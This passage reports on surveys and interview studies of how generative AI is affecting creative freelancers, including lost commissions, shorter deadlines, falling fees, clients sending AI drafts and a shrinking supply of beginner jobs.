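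In a 2025 University of Cambridge study, Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 people in the book industry, such as editors and agents. Thirty-nine per cent of the novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, according to the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Some had lost other work that supported their fiction, though their novel sales had not fallen. iAfrica gives copywriting as an example of this work and adds that some novelists blamed competition from AI-generated books for their losses.

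Surveys can catch losses that narrower studies miss because they cover a person's whole income. If a novelist who writes brochures for two months a year loses that work, a study of book sales would not show it, and a study of copywriters might not include the novelist. The fall in writing jobs on freelance marketplaces makes the novelists' reports of lost copywriting work plausible, even though few of them may have found their copywriting clients there.

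Just over half the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85 per cent expected it to lower their future income. These forecasts come from people who know publishing well but have no special knowledge of how AI will develop. Two-thirds of all respondents considered romance authors extremely threatened, which is consistent with Judge Chhabria's prediction about typical romance novels. A third of the novelists used AI themselves, mainly for tasks such as finding information.

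An older survey, of 787 members of the Society of Authors in January 2024, covers a wider range of authors. A third of the translators and a quarter of the illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. Only about 6 per cent of the society's roughly 12,500 members took part. The results also give little idea of how much work authors are losing in late 2026, nearly three years later.

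### Guessing why a client went quiet

Clients rarely explain why they have stopped offering work. One illustrator told Creative Boom that people used to message him constantly about album covers, merchandise and beer labels, but that the past year had been "a ghost town". His former clients may now be generating their artwork with AI, or they may have less money or have found another illustrator.

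The wording of a question can affect which explanation people give. When a survey asked creative freelancers about losing clients, 32.5 per cent named clients' lack of budget as the biggest reason, 23.8 per cent pricing pressure and 19.9 per cent market saturation, according to Prolific North's *More than half of creative freelancers report rising stress as budgets tighten*. AOI asked specifically about clients who chose AI. The two sets of answers could describe the same events, because a brewery might generate a label with AI after cutting its design budget. AOI warns against attributing all of illustrators' difficulties to AI, and points to the weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

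Some illustrators will blame AI for losing a client who ran out of money, while others will never learn that a client generated the picture instead of hiring them. The most reliable reports come from people whose clients told them that they had used AI. In *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, the illustrator Cedric Hohnstadt describes four clients in one year who had tried to generate a picture, disliked the result and asked him to make a better one. But clients who liked their generated pictures had no reason to contact him, so he could hear only from those for whom AI had failed.

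### Shorter deadlines

Generative AI is also changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out", the AOI says in The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. In the AOI's survey, 27 per cent of illustrators said clients had asked them to deliver work sooner, 新京报 reports. In *The Future of Creative Work*, by the software company Adobe, creative professionals said that clients expected faster work and that some pitch deadlines had shrunk from weeks to days. Adobe sells AI tools that it says will help people meet such deadlines.

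Creatives in Japan make the same complaint as those in Britain and America. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12 per cent said they had lost income because of generative AI. Many said clients wanted shorter deadlines and lower fees, often while requiring them to use AI. These findings come from a brief news summary, *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026), so the details are less certain than those from Britain.

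In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 65 per cent of visual artists said clients or employers expected the same turnaround as before, and 33 per cent said they now expected a shorter one. Almost all these artists disliked AI, so they had little reason to play down its effects, which makes the 65 per cent more convincing. However, they could answer only about work they still had. If an editor generated a picture because an illustrator could not deliver in time, the deadlines on the illustrator's other jobs would not change, so her answer would not reflect the lost job.

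A shorter deadline can cost an illustrator money even if she draws as quickly as before. The hypothetical picture of the sleeper took fourteen hours of drawing over ten working days. If the client allowed only five days, she could still finish it, but she would have less freedom to fit other commissions around it. The travelling editor's slow reply could also use up half her time.

Jiang and colleagues found that freelancers' clients often discouraged AI because of concerns about copyright, quality and reputation. One illustrator said her publishing clients strictly enforced bans on it, while advertising clients were more relaxed. Artists whose superiors encouraged AI, usually for efficiency, tended to be in formal employment. A book publisher with a comfortable deadline might gain little from getting a picture instantly and could anger the author.

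### Lower fees for faster work

In the AOI survey, 31 per cent of illustrators reported pressure to accept lower fees. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both.

One graphic designer said a logo used to take three to five days, and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes or less. If he meant eight-hour days of continuous work, AI would be 96 to 160 times faster. But he may have been comparing a person's whole turnaround time with only the time AI takes to generate a logo.

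Another participant said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5. The rule no longer held, and some now charged between $1 and $3. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he said. At $2 a logo, a designer must sell two and a half times as many to earn the same amount as at $5. But he blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then template sites such as Canva along with AI, so AI was probably not the only cause.

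Clients can also use AI's speed to bargain for lower pay without generating anything. One woman said that when she asks clients why they have offered her less, they reply, "I can do this with AI, too." They might be wrong, especially if they have forgotten the time needed to check the result, but she still has to decide whether to refuse the offer and risk losing the job.

Hasan calls the broader pattern the "adoption bind". Each freelancer has good reason to adopt AI, because rivals who use it can work faster and charge less. Once they all use it, competition forces them to pass much of the saving on to clients. By the elasticity formula, freelancers as a group then lose income unless the lower prices bring in enough extra orders.

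The interviews can't show how common price pressure is. Only three participants described it directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most participants were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, and the interviews don't include clients' accounts.

Envato's results also suggest that creatives keep little of the saving. Only one in four respondents reported any financial gain from AI, although 58 per cent used it every day. More than half of those who used AI had done so on important client work without telling the client. Some may have wanted to protect their fees. Rajpal's *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought it had taken less effort. Others may have worried about copyright or thought their choice of software was their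 own business.

### Clients who bring an AI draft

In the AOI survey, 62 per cent of illustrators had received AI-generated images in a brief or mood board, and clients had asked 36 per cent to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) also reports the second figure. A marketplace would record such a job as an ordinary commission. The illustrator might feel she had lost the part of the work she enjoyed most, though she might also welcome a clearer brief.

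An AI draft from a client does not necessarily save the designer or developer time. A Bangladeshi designer told Hasan that many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it as the brief, but she has to redo it in her own way. Another participant, a web developer, said clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a software project with AI and then get stuck, and that only a fairly senior developer can finish it.

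Rajpal argues that freelancers are moving from producing work to validating it. He reports from a continuing interview study that clients generate routine work themselves, then hire freelancers to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Translators went through a similar change earlier. Clients pay them less to correct a machine translation than to translate from scratch, although correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care.

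The effect on hourly pay depends on how long the corrections take. Suppose a writer used to earn £200 for an article that took four hours, and now earns £100 for correcting a generated one. If the corrections take two hours, she still makes £50 an hour and has time for another job, if she can find one. If she needs four hours to check every fact, she makes £25 an hour.

If Rajpal is mainly describing small corrections, his account is compatible with Chin and colleagues' finding that AI-related jobs on Upwork had larger budgets.

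Rajpal also predicts that AI will eventually take over the correcting, leaving freelancers who had spent years repairing drafts with neither their old skills nor valuable new ones. But the Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted far too many failed projects, which suggests that clients will need people to check some kinds of work for a while yet. Correcting may also teach more than Rajpal allows, since editors learn from working on other people's bad prose.

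Employees' work can change in the same way while their official job stays the same. Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian woman, joined a publisher as an illustrator but "ended up becoming a prompt editor", according to a Straits Times report that SmarterArticles describes. Her title and contract didn't change, so payroll records would still have listed her as an illustrator. She resigned after her Instagram post about the job reached about seven million views and brought her commissions for a children's book and for theme park characters. Few other illustrators could expect to leave such a job this way.

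### Fewer starter jobs

Eleven of the 16 Bangladeshi freelancers who said AI was replacing work thought it mainly threatened others, such as beginners, people who did not update their skills, or people in other fields. A web developer said his field was still in demand but that AI had badly affected graphic design and content writing. These answers may be accurate, but it is also comforting to believe that only less capable people are at risk.

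Several of the participants' examples point to beginners' work, such as banners, short essays and simple logos. One participant said that junior positions had disappeared and that one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people. He was describing what he had seen and may have exaggerated, but his account fits the payroll evidence of weaker hiring among young people in jobs exposed to AI.

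An agency can pay a junior to learn beside an art director, but freelancers usually improve by doing small paid jobs and collecting reviews, and they have few other ways to learn. If clients generate their own simple logos with AI, a freelancer may never build the portfolio needed to win more difficult logo work. AI could also help freelancers learn new techniques and produce better samples, although clients may value samples less if anyone could generate them.

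Hasan suggests that marketplaces could measure this by tracking the share of jobs that new accounts win. They would also need to count the new accounts. If newcomers' share of jobs stayed at 10 per cent while their number doubled, the average share per newcomer would halve.
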